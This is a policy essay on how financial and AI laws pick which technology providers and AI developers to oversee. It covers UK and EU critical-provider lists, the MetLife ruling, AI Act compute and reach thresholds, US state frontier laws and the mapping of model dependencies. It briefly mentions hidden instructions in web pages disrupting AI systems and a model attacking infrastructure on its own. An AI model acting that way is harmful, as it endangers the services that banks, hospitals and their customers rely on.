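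The authorities must update the list every year. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) argues that some companies left off the first list might meet the criteria, and mentions a global outage on the day the list was published. A fault at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, made ChatGPT and many other services unavailable. Cloudflare was not on the list. The outage shows that a list based mainly on financial firms' contracts can omit a widely used supplier. It doesn't prove that Cloudflare should have been included, because the criteria concern critical functions in finance, not the number of websites affected.

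### Recommendations that providers can refuse

Each provider designated in the EU gets a lead overseer, which is one of the three European authorities. The overseer can request information, inspect the provider's premises and recommend changes. The provider then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

Fines can only be used to enforce the overseer's requests for information, inspections and follow-up reports. They can reach 1 percent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €100 billion would pay at most about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. That is enough to make hiding information unattractive, but a company that hands over every document but rejects the overseer's recommendation doesn't face this fine.

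If a provider refuses to fix a serious weakness, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of its service. This has the same drawback as the UK's power to restrict services, and it puts the burden of switching providers on the customers. Publicity may work better, since overseers can disclose a refusal and the provider's banking customers may then ask questions.

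Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg have companies on both the UK and EU lists. In January 2026 the British and European authorities signed an outline agreement to cooperate on oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). Cooperation could spare providers from repeating similar tests, and a weakness that one authority finds in a shared system probably matters to the other too.

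### The American cost test

The United States has no equivalent list of critical technology suppliers. Its main power to designate firms outside banking comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and applies to financial companies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, can place such a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. The council has used this power on four firms: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife.

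The council designated MetLife, a life insurer, in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation, finding that the council had departed from its own guidance without explanation. The council had said in the guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences. The Basel score also measures only the consequences, but the Basel Committee chose that approach openly.

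Collyer also ruled that the council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The law required the council to consider any other risk-related factors it deemed appropriate. A year earlier, in a case about power plant emissions, the Supreme Court had held that a regulator could not call a rule "appropriate" while ignoring its costs. Collyer applied the same reasoning to designation. The costs were relevant to risk because MetLife had argued that they could weaken the company.

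The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right. By the end of that year the council had also released the other three firms. In 2019 it adopted guidance that extended the cost test to all designations. Before designating a company, it would first try to address risky activities across the industry, then estimate how likely the company was to get into distress and check that the benefits of designation exceeded the costs. The council removed these requirements in November 2023. It argued that nobody could usefully estimate the probability and cost of a financial crisis in advance, and that the law didn't require it to try.

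A regulator that ignores costs can designate too many firms, but one that must prove its case with numbers may never designate a hub, because too few failures are on record, especially in AI. A workable compromise would require the regulator to estimate costs and benefits roughly and state its assumptions, and would let it act when the benefits look larger than the costs under most reasonable assumptions.

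Neither version of the guidance could extend designation to a cloud company or an AI developer, because the law covers only companies with at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets in financial activities. But US regulators can also reach technology suppliers through the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets them examine many of the services a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. This power doesn't depend on how many banks use the supplier, so it can reach small suppliers too. However, it involves no public designation and no extra requirements specific to hubs.

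### Cloud hosts and model developers

The UK's nine designations and the EU's first list include no company chosen for its AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic appear on neither list. Google and Microsoft, which are also leaders in AI, are listed for services such as storing data and running software for financial firms. The Google entity on the UK list is Google Cloud EMEA Limited, not Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

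The line between the two is less clear in practice, because cloud companies also sell access to models. A bank can use Gemini through Google's cloud, Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's and OpenAI's models through Microsoft's. In the UK, regulators could treat such a service as material without a new designation, because the cloud company is already on the list. The Treasury identifies the material services in a letter to the company, so the public can't tell from the list whether any of them involve AI models.

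Even then, oversight would cover only part of the risk. Suppose a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud to screen payments for fraud. The regulators could ask whether Amazon can keep the service running if a data centre fails, and how it manages its dependence on Anthropic, but they would have no direct authority over how Anthropic tests a new version of the model. If another bank bought the same model directly from Anthropic, even the hosting would fall outside the regime unless the model ran on a designated company's cloud.

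The regimes are also less suited to bad decisions by a model than to outages and breaches, the failures that their rules on testing, recovery and cybersecurity are designed for. When a model keeps running but makes the same mistake at 50 banks, no service has stopped and there may be nothing to recover. A regulator could argue that a fraud screen that misses fraud has failed, and the UK test covers failure as well as disruption. But the regulator would still need standards for the quality of a model's decisions, and resilience rules contain few of them.

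### Whether to designate AI developers

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to serious harm. The Treasury had had the power to designate providers for over a year but had not yet used it.

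The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority all rejected the charge, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury replied that existing rules already required financial firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI, and that it was gathering evidence for possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The reply did not satisfy the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, who was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" but gave the Bank some credit for acting, Computer Weekly reported.

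The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), explained its reasons in a letter to Hillier, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She confirmed that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services threatened financial stability. But she said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, such as text-generating models and agents, in a way that created systemic risk. She expected the risk to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms planned to use much more of it.

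Breeden described several measures that don't require a designation. A public-private group is studying concentration among model providers. An industry taskforce has published a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms, along with two scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks that firms can use to test themselves. The Bank is also adding AI scenarios to its tests of the financial sector. These measures help banks prepare and can start sooner than a designation, but they don't oblige model developers to do anything.

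The committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The five firms named in November were not AI developers either. If regulators recommended designating one in December 2026, a decision would normally come around June 2027.

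That delay weakens the case for waiting until the risk is clearly systemic. Suppose regulators want a designation in effect by the time a fifth of major banks could not process payments without a certain model, and that this share doubles every six months. If they start the process when the share reaches a fifth, it will be two-fifths when the designation takes effect. To meet their target, they would have to start when it was a tenth. The calculation depends entirely on the assumed growth, but Breeden's warning about a rapid increase is a reason to begin gathering evidence on individual AI developers early.

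The government's two main reasons for keeping the list short are that the regime targets systemic risk, which few suppliers can cause, and that the requirements should be proportionate to the danger. Both fit the case for targeting hubs, as does the limited time supervisors have. But none of these is a particular reason to leave out AI developers. Three developers hold most of the business market for models, so adding them would lengthen the UK list only from nine to twelve.

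A better argument for not designating AI developers is that banks may find models easier to replace than clouds. Moving a bank's data and software out of a cloud can take years, whereas an application can sometimes switch to another developer's model the same day. But the new model may behave differently, so a bank that uses AI to approve loans would have to test it first. The argument is therefore much stronger for a chatbot that answers routine questions than for an agent that makes payments. The UK survey reported by Wraight does not show how much of the AI from outside suppliers is easy to replace, because it counts all of it in one figure.

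### On the list or off it

A bank's surcharge rises with its importance as a hub, but regulators either designate a technology provider as critical or do not. A designated provider that serves 12 percent of Europe's insurers has the same legal duties as one that serves 60 percent, though overseers may inspect the larger one more often.

Once a provider is on the list, it has no regulatory reason to stop growing, because additional customers bring no additional requirements. The UK's planned fees, now under consultation, would recover the cost of oversight rather than charge for risk. Whether a provider falls just above or just below the threshold also matters a great deal. In the EU, a provider that serves 10.1 percent of firms in its only category could lose its designation by giving up a few small customers, even though financial firms would depend on it almost as much as before. Two or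 three levels of duties would reduce both problems, for instance if the most widely used providers had to run harder tests and accept more frequent inspections.

The other large gap is that the UK and EU designation tests measure only a provider's importance to finance. UK law does refer to essential activities carried out by anyone, anywhere, but only when assessing services to financial firms, and the final test is always whether the financial system is at risk. The EU counts financial firms and their assets. A model that ran the scheduling software in every hospital but had few customers in finance could meet neither test, however many patients its failure would affect.

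A financial regulator that ignores other sectors can also make the wrong decision about a provider that does serve finance. Suppose designating an AI developer would cost £20 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a severe failure from 2 to 1.5 percent. If the failure would cost the financial sector £3 billion, designation would save the sector an average of £15 million a year, and a regulator counting only that saving would reject it under a cost test like the one in the MetLife ruling. If the failure would also cost hospitals, power companies and other users £3 billion, the total saving would be £30 million a year, and designation would be worthwhile.

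The gap is only partial, because making a data centre more reliable for banks usually makes it more reliable for its other customers too. Some other laws also cover more sectors. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity applies to many cloud and data centre companies, mostly based on their type and size rather than how many organisations depend on them. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as energy and health. But a supplier of moderate importance to ten sectors could still stay off every list if each regulator looks only at its own sector and no one adds up the dependence across all ten.

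## How frontier AI laws choose which developers to cover

A frontier AI law can apply across sectors, so it could cover a model that every hospital uses but no bank does. Like the banking rules for G-SIBs, such laws place extra duties on a few firms. But they mostly select firms by their size or their models' capability, whereas the G-SIB score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to others.

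The EU's AI Act is a partial exception because it lets regulators consider how many people and businesses use a model, although its definition of systemic risk limits their ability to do so.

### Capability first, reach second

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues divide the definition into three parts. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it. It must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

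The first two parts describe a hub fairly well, but the third seems to exclude any hub that is not at the frontier. If "specific" means that weaker models must not pose the risk at all, hardly any risk qualifies, because older models can also discriminate or help with cyberattacks. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with some regret, that it probably means the risk has to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose an old model and a new one each wrongly reject 3 percent of qualified job applicants. The risk is no higher in the new model, so it would not count as systemic even if every large employer used the old one.

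Because the category depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, a model can also drop out of it when better ones appear, even if the same hospitals still use it.

Regulators do not have to apply this definition to every model from scratch, because the EU AI Act's *Article 51* provides two routes to classification. The first is capability, which the law presumes once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model. A common estimate of training compute is

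operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission explains that good safeguards generally won't help the developer's case, because they reduce a systemic risk but the model still presents one.

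Under the second route, the Commission designates a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if it falls below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model itself, including its training data and benchmark results. The other two are the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

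It is doubtful that reach alone would be enough for the Commission to designate a model. One of the Act's recitals treats a large market impact from reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but recitals explain the law and are not binding like its articles. The definition in Article 3(65) requires those capabilities in every case. A developer whose model was designated only for its reach would have an obvious ground for challenging the decision in court.

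The European Commission has shown no public sign of testing the point. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names no designated model, and its answers to common questions describe designation only as a power it can use. The law's 2026 amendments did not settle the matter either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, which contain the classification rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of which concerns the systemic-risk test.

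Classification has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### How to count the people who depend on a model

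*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the Commission could measure a model's reach. It was written for the Commission's research centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Every month, each company that offers the model would report how many registered users had sent it more than a certain number of requests. It would also count unregistered visitors, by their internet addresses, and customers who use an API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. They expect that a few hundred companies would have to report, and suggest that reach should matter only once a model has millions of users.

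A count of API customers can greatly understate how many people use a model, because one customer may run an app for a million people. Röttger and colleagues would therefore have the app's operator report its own users too. This works when people type their requests to the model, but the proposal deliberately leaves out anyone affected by a model without using it, such as someone whose email passes through an AI spam filter. If such people counted, the total for each major model would include almost everyone on the internet, and the measure would no longer distinguish between those models.

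Counting users suits the danger that concerns Röttger and colleagues, a biased chatbot gradually changing what its users believe, but it suits hubs less well. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software calls a model in the background to arrange 2,000 operations a week. No doctor or patient interacts with the model, so the count includes only one user, the company that makes the software, even though staff would have to reschedule all those operations by hand if the model failed.

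The study by Röttger and colleagues excludes the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare. They also judge that reach alone cannot plausibly cause a catastrophe. That judgement is reasonable for bias but less so for an outage that hits many hospitals at once.

Another EU law uses reach as its main test. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Hacker and colleagues point out, coverage does not depend on whether a platform is among the most advanced, so an old platform stays covered for as long as enough people use it. But these duties do not apply to an AI model that runs inside other companies' software, because it is neither a platform nor a search engine.

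### Thresholds in the United States

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first prominent American bill based on training compute. It would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and cost over $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*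 (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

Revenue is somewhat related to how much others depend on a developer, since a company with many paying customers usually earns more. But it doesn't count people who use a free model, and ten customers who pay $60 million each add more to it than 10,000 who pay $50,000 each. It also lags, so a developer whose revenue jumps from $400 million to $4 billion in one year does not face California's heavier duties until the next.

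### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should select companies by their own characteristics rather than those of their models. It first objects that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power after a user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, raises a similar doubt about the EU's threshold, questioning whether training compute is even a necessary criterion for risk.

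Compute is also hard to define. Legislators have to decide whether it includes the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a training run that crashed. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators can answer such questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and developers to exploit the differences. The EU has answered some of them. For example, it counts the computing power used to generate artificial data, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the power used to train the model that generated the data.

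A stronger argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model, so rules that apply model by model could miss them. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, one that can carry out complex tasks by itself and a weaker one that contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon.

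Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A regulator can approve a pill once because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But bad management can quickly make a bank's safe product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A widely used AI system needs similar continuous attention. An attacker could disrupt businesses across the economy by hiding instructions in web pages that the system reads, even if the model itself had no catastrophic abilities.

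This last argument is about hubs, but its example of a trigger is based on spending and would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Spending roughly indicates which companies are at the frontier, and a high threshold exempts start-ups, but it doesn't show whose systems others rely on. A rule for companies could instead use a measure of reliance, such as the number of organisations that would have to stop work within a day if the company's service failed.

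Like the fixed coefficients in the US surcharge on banks, a fixed dollar threshold covers more firms as the industry grows, even if those firms are no closer to the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the figure to need occasional updates, but fewer than a compute threshold would, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

They consider two objections. The first is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. They answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities could spread to many smaller companies that the law doesn't cover. They admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

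### Summit and Mortar

Two invented firms show how these tests work. Summit has trained one of the world's most capable models, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It spends $3 billion a year on research but has only 40 customers and $200 million in revenue. Mortar trained its model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is less capable than those at the frontier, but it is cheap and reliable. Software makers have built it into 4,000 products, which 60,000 European organisations use. Mortar spends $150 million a year on research and has $700 million in revenue.

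| Rule | Test | Summit | Mortar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | More than 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Not covered |
| EU designation | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | Already covered | Possible |
| California, all duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustration | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Not covered |
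| Digital Services Act | Platform or search engine with 45 million monthly EU users | Not covered | Not covered |

California's law produces the oddest results. Summit meets the compute threshold but has too little revenue, so it faces only the lighter duties. Mortar faces none, despite its high revenue, because it uses too little compute. The combined test works well for today's leading developers, which easily pass both parts, but it can miss a firm with extreme compute or revenue but not both.

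Designation by the European Commission is the only route in the table that could cover Mortar, and it depends on how the Commission counts business users. Mortar has 4,000 direct business customers, well short of the 10,000 needed for the presumption of reach. If the 60,000 organisations that use those customers' products also count, Mortar has six times as many as it needs. The choice is like the one between counting direct links and using eigenvector centrality. Annex XIII refers to business users to whom the model "has been made available", which does not clearly settle whether indirect users count.

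Financial regulators could designate Mortar as a critical provider only if enough banks used those products for essential work.

### Supervisors inside the developers

Any threshold that legislators choose in advance will miss some firms and cover others needlessly. A regulator with wide powers could correct for this by investigating a developer and deciding what it needs to do. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervising companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta this way. Unlike ordinary inspectors, supervisors have both extensive rights to information and considerable discretion over how to act on it.

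Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions because no other approach can control the risks while preserving the benefits of innovation.

In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people supervising each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams read internal reports, some of them daily, and question managers about their decisions. They usually start with the bank's own risk management system and examine the underlying data when something looks wrong. Supervisors of an AI developer could similarly review its safety tests and the records of what its models have done. They could also ask for a list of its main customers and find out how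 each would cope with an outage, which none of the thresholds above measures.

The number of staff required limits how many firms a government can treat this way. Assigning teams of 20 to five developers would take 100 people, but adding 50 firms like Mortar would bring the total to 1,100, in a field where governments struggle to hire experts. A legislature would still need a test to decide which firms get a team.

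One serious objection is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee. Some hope for a well-paid job at one of these firms, and others adopt the views of the people they meet every week. Discretion makes capture harder to detect, because a lenient supervisor may not be breaking any rule. A government can rotate its staff and make them wait before joining a firm they have supervised, but rotation loses some of the detailed knowledge that makes supervision worthwhile.

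Discretion can also be too harsh. An official might punish a developer for its politics and call the decision a safety measure. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would help, though courts can be slow, and MetLife waited more than a year for a ruling. Wills's argument is strongest for a handful of developers whose work changes too quickly for detailed rules. For a firm like Mortar, ordinary standards for reliability and notice might address most of the problem, in which case the firm would not meet his first condition.

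The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would introduce something like supervision by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A separate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The third major proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

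### A banker's case for controls before release

Financial regulators have begun to ask for controls on developers too. In 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that he urged them to prioritize the safe release of advanced models and warned that many countries lack effective procedures for managing how companies develop and release such models.

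Bailey's concern is different from the one behind the lists of critical providers. A model could harm a bank that doesn't use it, because someone could use the model, or the model could act by itself, to attack a cloud company or software supplier on which many banks depend. PYMNTS interprets the letter as a call for authorities to ensure that developers have adequate tests and security before release, instead of leaving banks to contain the risk afterwards. Bailey also wants banks to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch after a major attack. The letter has no legal force because the Board can coordinate regulators but cannot compel them.

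In this scenario, Summit's capable model could help someone break into Mortar's widely used one, so a regulator can intervene at either company. Suppose Summit and three other developers each have a model that leads to one serious attack on Mortar every 100 years on average, and a quarter of the attacks succeed. Mortar then suffers a successful attack about once a century, or 1 percent a year. Controls that halved the attacks from Summit's model alone would cut that rate only to 0.875 percent, because the other three models would remain available. If Mortar halved the share of attacks that succeed, the rate would fall to 0.5 percent.

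Protecting the hub therefore has an advantage over controls on developers when several developers have similar capabilities and the law does not cover them all. That advantage would disappear if the controls applied to all four developers. Only controls on developers help against dangers that do not pass through a hub, such as a biological weapon.

### One threshold for two dangers

Hacker and colleagues recommend separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to cover. A legislature may have good practical reasons, such as saving enforcement resources, to cover only the most advanced models, without implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm. This separation would make the law's gaps clearer, but someone would still have to decide whether the law should cover Mortar.

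A law could compromise by combining a developer's capability and reach into a single score. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1 for Summit, Mortar and a third firm, Midway, which is moderately high on both.

| Firm | Capability | Reach | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Mortar | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Midway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

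Midway ranks first whether the two scores are multiplied or averaged. Multiplying them, as Mehta's compute-at-risk formula does with its inputs, gives Summit a result near zero. Averaging gives Summit a higher result, but a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover any firm that scores 0.5 on both measures. If misuse becomes a serious danger only near the frontier, and outages only when dependence is very high, the law should cover Summit and Mortar before Midway. It can do this by setting a separate threshold for each measure, for example by covering any firm that scores above 0.8 on either one.

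The two firms also need different duties. Summit should protect its model from theft and test for dangerous abilities before release. Mortar should give customers notice before it withdraws a version, and look for errors that would affect thousands of products at once. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, is much better suited to Summit. According to Hacker and colleagues, the code specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Mortar's model may be too weak to cause most of these, and they do not include outages.

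Adapting such a code may not require a second law. Röttger and colleagues examined a late draft and found that attack testing and protection against theft mainly address capability, but that most of the other duties, such as documenting and reducing risks, could apply equally well to reach. They also warn that a wider scope would mean paperwork for more companies, require regulators to have a second kind of expertise, and could draw attention away from the most dangerous models.

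Those costs would be modest at first because the two lists would overlap. The three developers with most of the business market also make some of the most capable models, so existing thresholds already cover them, although mainly for dangers other than the outages a hospital might fear. The second list would add firms like Mortar, whose models are old or cheap but hard to remove. It would still omit the connectors and gateways between models and applications, because they contain no model and so have no training compute or model users to count.

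## How much of the AI dependency network can be seen, and how fast it changes

A regulator that wants to cover a firm like Mortar, the invented developer of a modest but widely used model, first has to discover that 60,000 organisations depend on that model. Bank regulators can trace dependence more easily because a loan between two banks appears in the accounts of both, and some countries make banks report it. Dependence on an AI model may not appear in anyone's accounts, and a software update can create or end it overnight.

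### What bank regulators know

Germany's central bank has an unusually complete record of lending between banks in its register of large loans, which was the source for the German simulation described earlier. *Filling in the Blanks* (Anand, Craig and von Peter, 2014) used this register to reconstruct the network as of mid-2003. The network had 1,779 active banks and 18,624 links, or 0.59 percent of possible links. The average bank had borrowed from about 11 others.

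Most authorities know less. They usually have each bank's total lending to other banks and its total borrowing from them, and perhaps its largest loans, but not who owes whom. The standard way to fill the gaps spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow:

estimated loan from i to j = Aᵢ × Lⱼ / T

Here Aᵢ is everything bank i has lent to other banks, Lⱼ is everything bank j has borrowed from them, and T is the total of all such loans. The method, which researchers call maximum entropy, needs a correction for banks that both lend and borrow, since no bank lends to itself.

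Anand and colleagues propose the opposite extreme, minimum density, which fits the same totals with as few loans as possible. They reason that each lending relationship costs a bank money to maintain. Suppose bank P has lent 6 and bank Q has lent 4, while banks R and S have each borrowed 5.

| Loan | Maximum entropy | Minimum density |
|---|---|---|
| P to R | 3 | 5 |
| P to S | 3 | 1 |
| Q to R | 2 | 0 |
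| Q to S | 2 | 4 |

Suppose also that Q has capital of 3 and S fails without repaying anything. Q loses 2 and survives in the first estimate, but loses 4 and fails in the second. Both estimates fit the totals, so the totals can't show which is right.

In the German data, maximum entropy filled in 92.8 percent of all possible links, 158 times the true number, while minimum density produced 3,450 links, less than a fifth of the true number. In simulated bank failures, maximum entropy understated contagion and minimum density mostly overstated it. When a failed bank's creditors lost 10 percent of their claims, contagion involved 4 banks under maximum entropy, 72 under minimum density and 6 in the real network. A regulator can run both methods to get a range, but in this case the range was wide.

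*The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017) compared seven methods of estimating financial links on 25 real markets in 13 jurisdictions. No method was best overall. Methods that produced few links were better at identifying who dealt with whom, while those that spread loans widely were better at estimating the amounts and best at ranking banks by how much of other banks' assets their failure would endanger. This supports the idea that a regulator can rank hubs without knowing every link.

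*Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) found that estimates from balance sheets usually came close to the total level of systemic risk but misjudged individual banks. Even the totals were well off after the failure of Lehman Brothers and after the European Central Bank's large lending programme of 2012. A regulator that designates firms one at a time depends on the estimates for individual firms, which are less reliable than the totals.

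All these methods reconstruct a network from totals that banks already report, and AI regulators have no such totals. A developer knows how many customers pay for access to its models, and a hospital could count the models it uses, but in most sectors neither has to report that number to a regulator.

### Contracts and lists of components

Suppose a bank buys a document-checking tool from a software company. The tool sends its requests to a gateway, which routes each one to a model from one of three developers, and each developer rents computers from a cloud company. The EU's registers of technology contracts, which the European authorities use to designate critical providers, would include the bank's contract with the software company and perhaps the software company's main subcontractors. But the gateway could switch developers from one day to the next, so even a correct entry might soon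 be out of date.

UK financial firms must also map the people and technology behind each of their important services. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this mapping often misses AI, because the teams that check models for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with the teams that keep services running. A bank could fix that by itself, but not the larger problem Shelby describes, that no firm can tell on its own how many others depend on the same model.

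Published lists of subcontractors can show dependencies outside finance. EU data protection law requires a supplier to get its customer's authorisation before it passes personal data to a subcontractor, so many software companies publish a list of the subcontractors they use. Such a list can show that a hospital's scheduling tool uses a particular AI developer. It doesn't have to show whether the tool would stop working without that developer or only lose a feature that summarises notes, and it can omit subcontractors that handle no personal data.

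A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The AI version adds models, training data and licences. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 models that had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Nearly all identified the model and its publisher, 73 percent included a licence and 39 percent named the training data, but only 211 of the lists had a meaningful description.

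Some of these gaps may come from the software that generated the lists. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many developers include one in their documentation. Even a complete bill of materials would not identify hubs on its own, because it lists what a product depends on, not what depends on it. To count the products that contain a given model, a regulator would have to collect lists from every company that might use it.

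### What public models reveal

Hugging Face also contains a partial map of how models descend from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents family trees for its 1.86 million models, built from labels that publishers had attached. One IBM model had 18 direct descendants, which other developers had made by retraining or compressing it, and a total of 146 over several generations. Counting only direct links would have missed 128. All of these descendants could have inherited a flaw in the original, although an outage at IBM would not stop them from working.

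Family trees of AI models are only as accurate as the labels they are built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 29.6 percent of 1.92 million models name the model they came from and 7.1 percent name their training data. Some of the others were new models with no parent to name, but *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one critical label missing or wrong. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that only 27.9 percent of those who publish models and 31.4 percent of those who reuse them had managed to trace a model's ancestry.

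Openness about training data has also declined. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but 39 percent in 2025. Researchers have begun to fill in missing labels, much as bank researchers estimate loans missing from their data. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) fills them in using the configuration file that comes with a model. The method can recover facts that a publisher left out, but not who uses the model.

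*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) comes closest to the map a regulator needs, because it starts with models and looks for their users. A security database had flagged 16,977 Hugging Face models as unsafe, for instance because loading the file could run hidden code. The researchers searched public code for the models' exact names and found 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 projects. They also found 419 adapted versions, 185 software packages and over 1,200 public applications on Hugging Face. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications.

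It is encouraging that three researchers could do this with public search tools. A regulator could use the same method to warn users when someone discovers a serious flaw. However, a model's name in a project doesn't prove that anyone runs the program. The search also could not find renamed copies or models in private code, where a bank's or hospital's models would normally be.

Four kinds of dependence are likely to stay hidden unless someone has a duty to report them.

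| Hidden dependence | Why existing records miss it | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| A model inside another product | The customer's contract is with the product's maker | The maker |
| A supplier's own supplier | The customer has no contract with it | The supplier |
| A gateway that routes requests | The model can change from one request to the next | The gateway company |
| An open-weight model that a firm runs privately | The developer can't see the copy in use | The firm |

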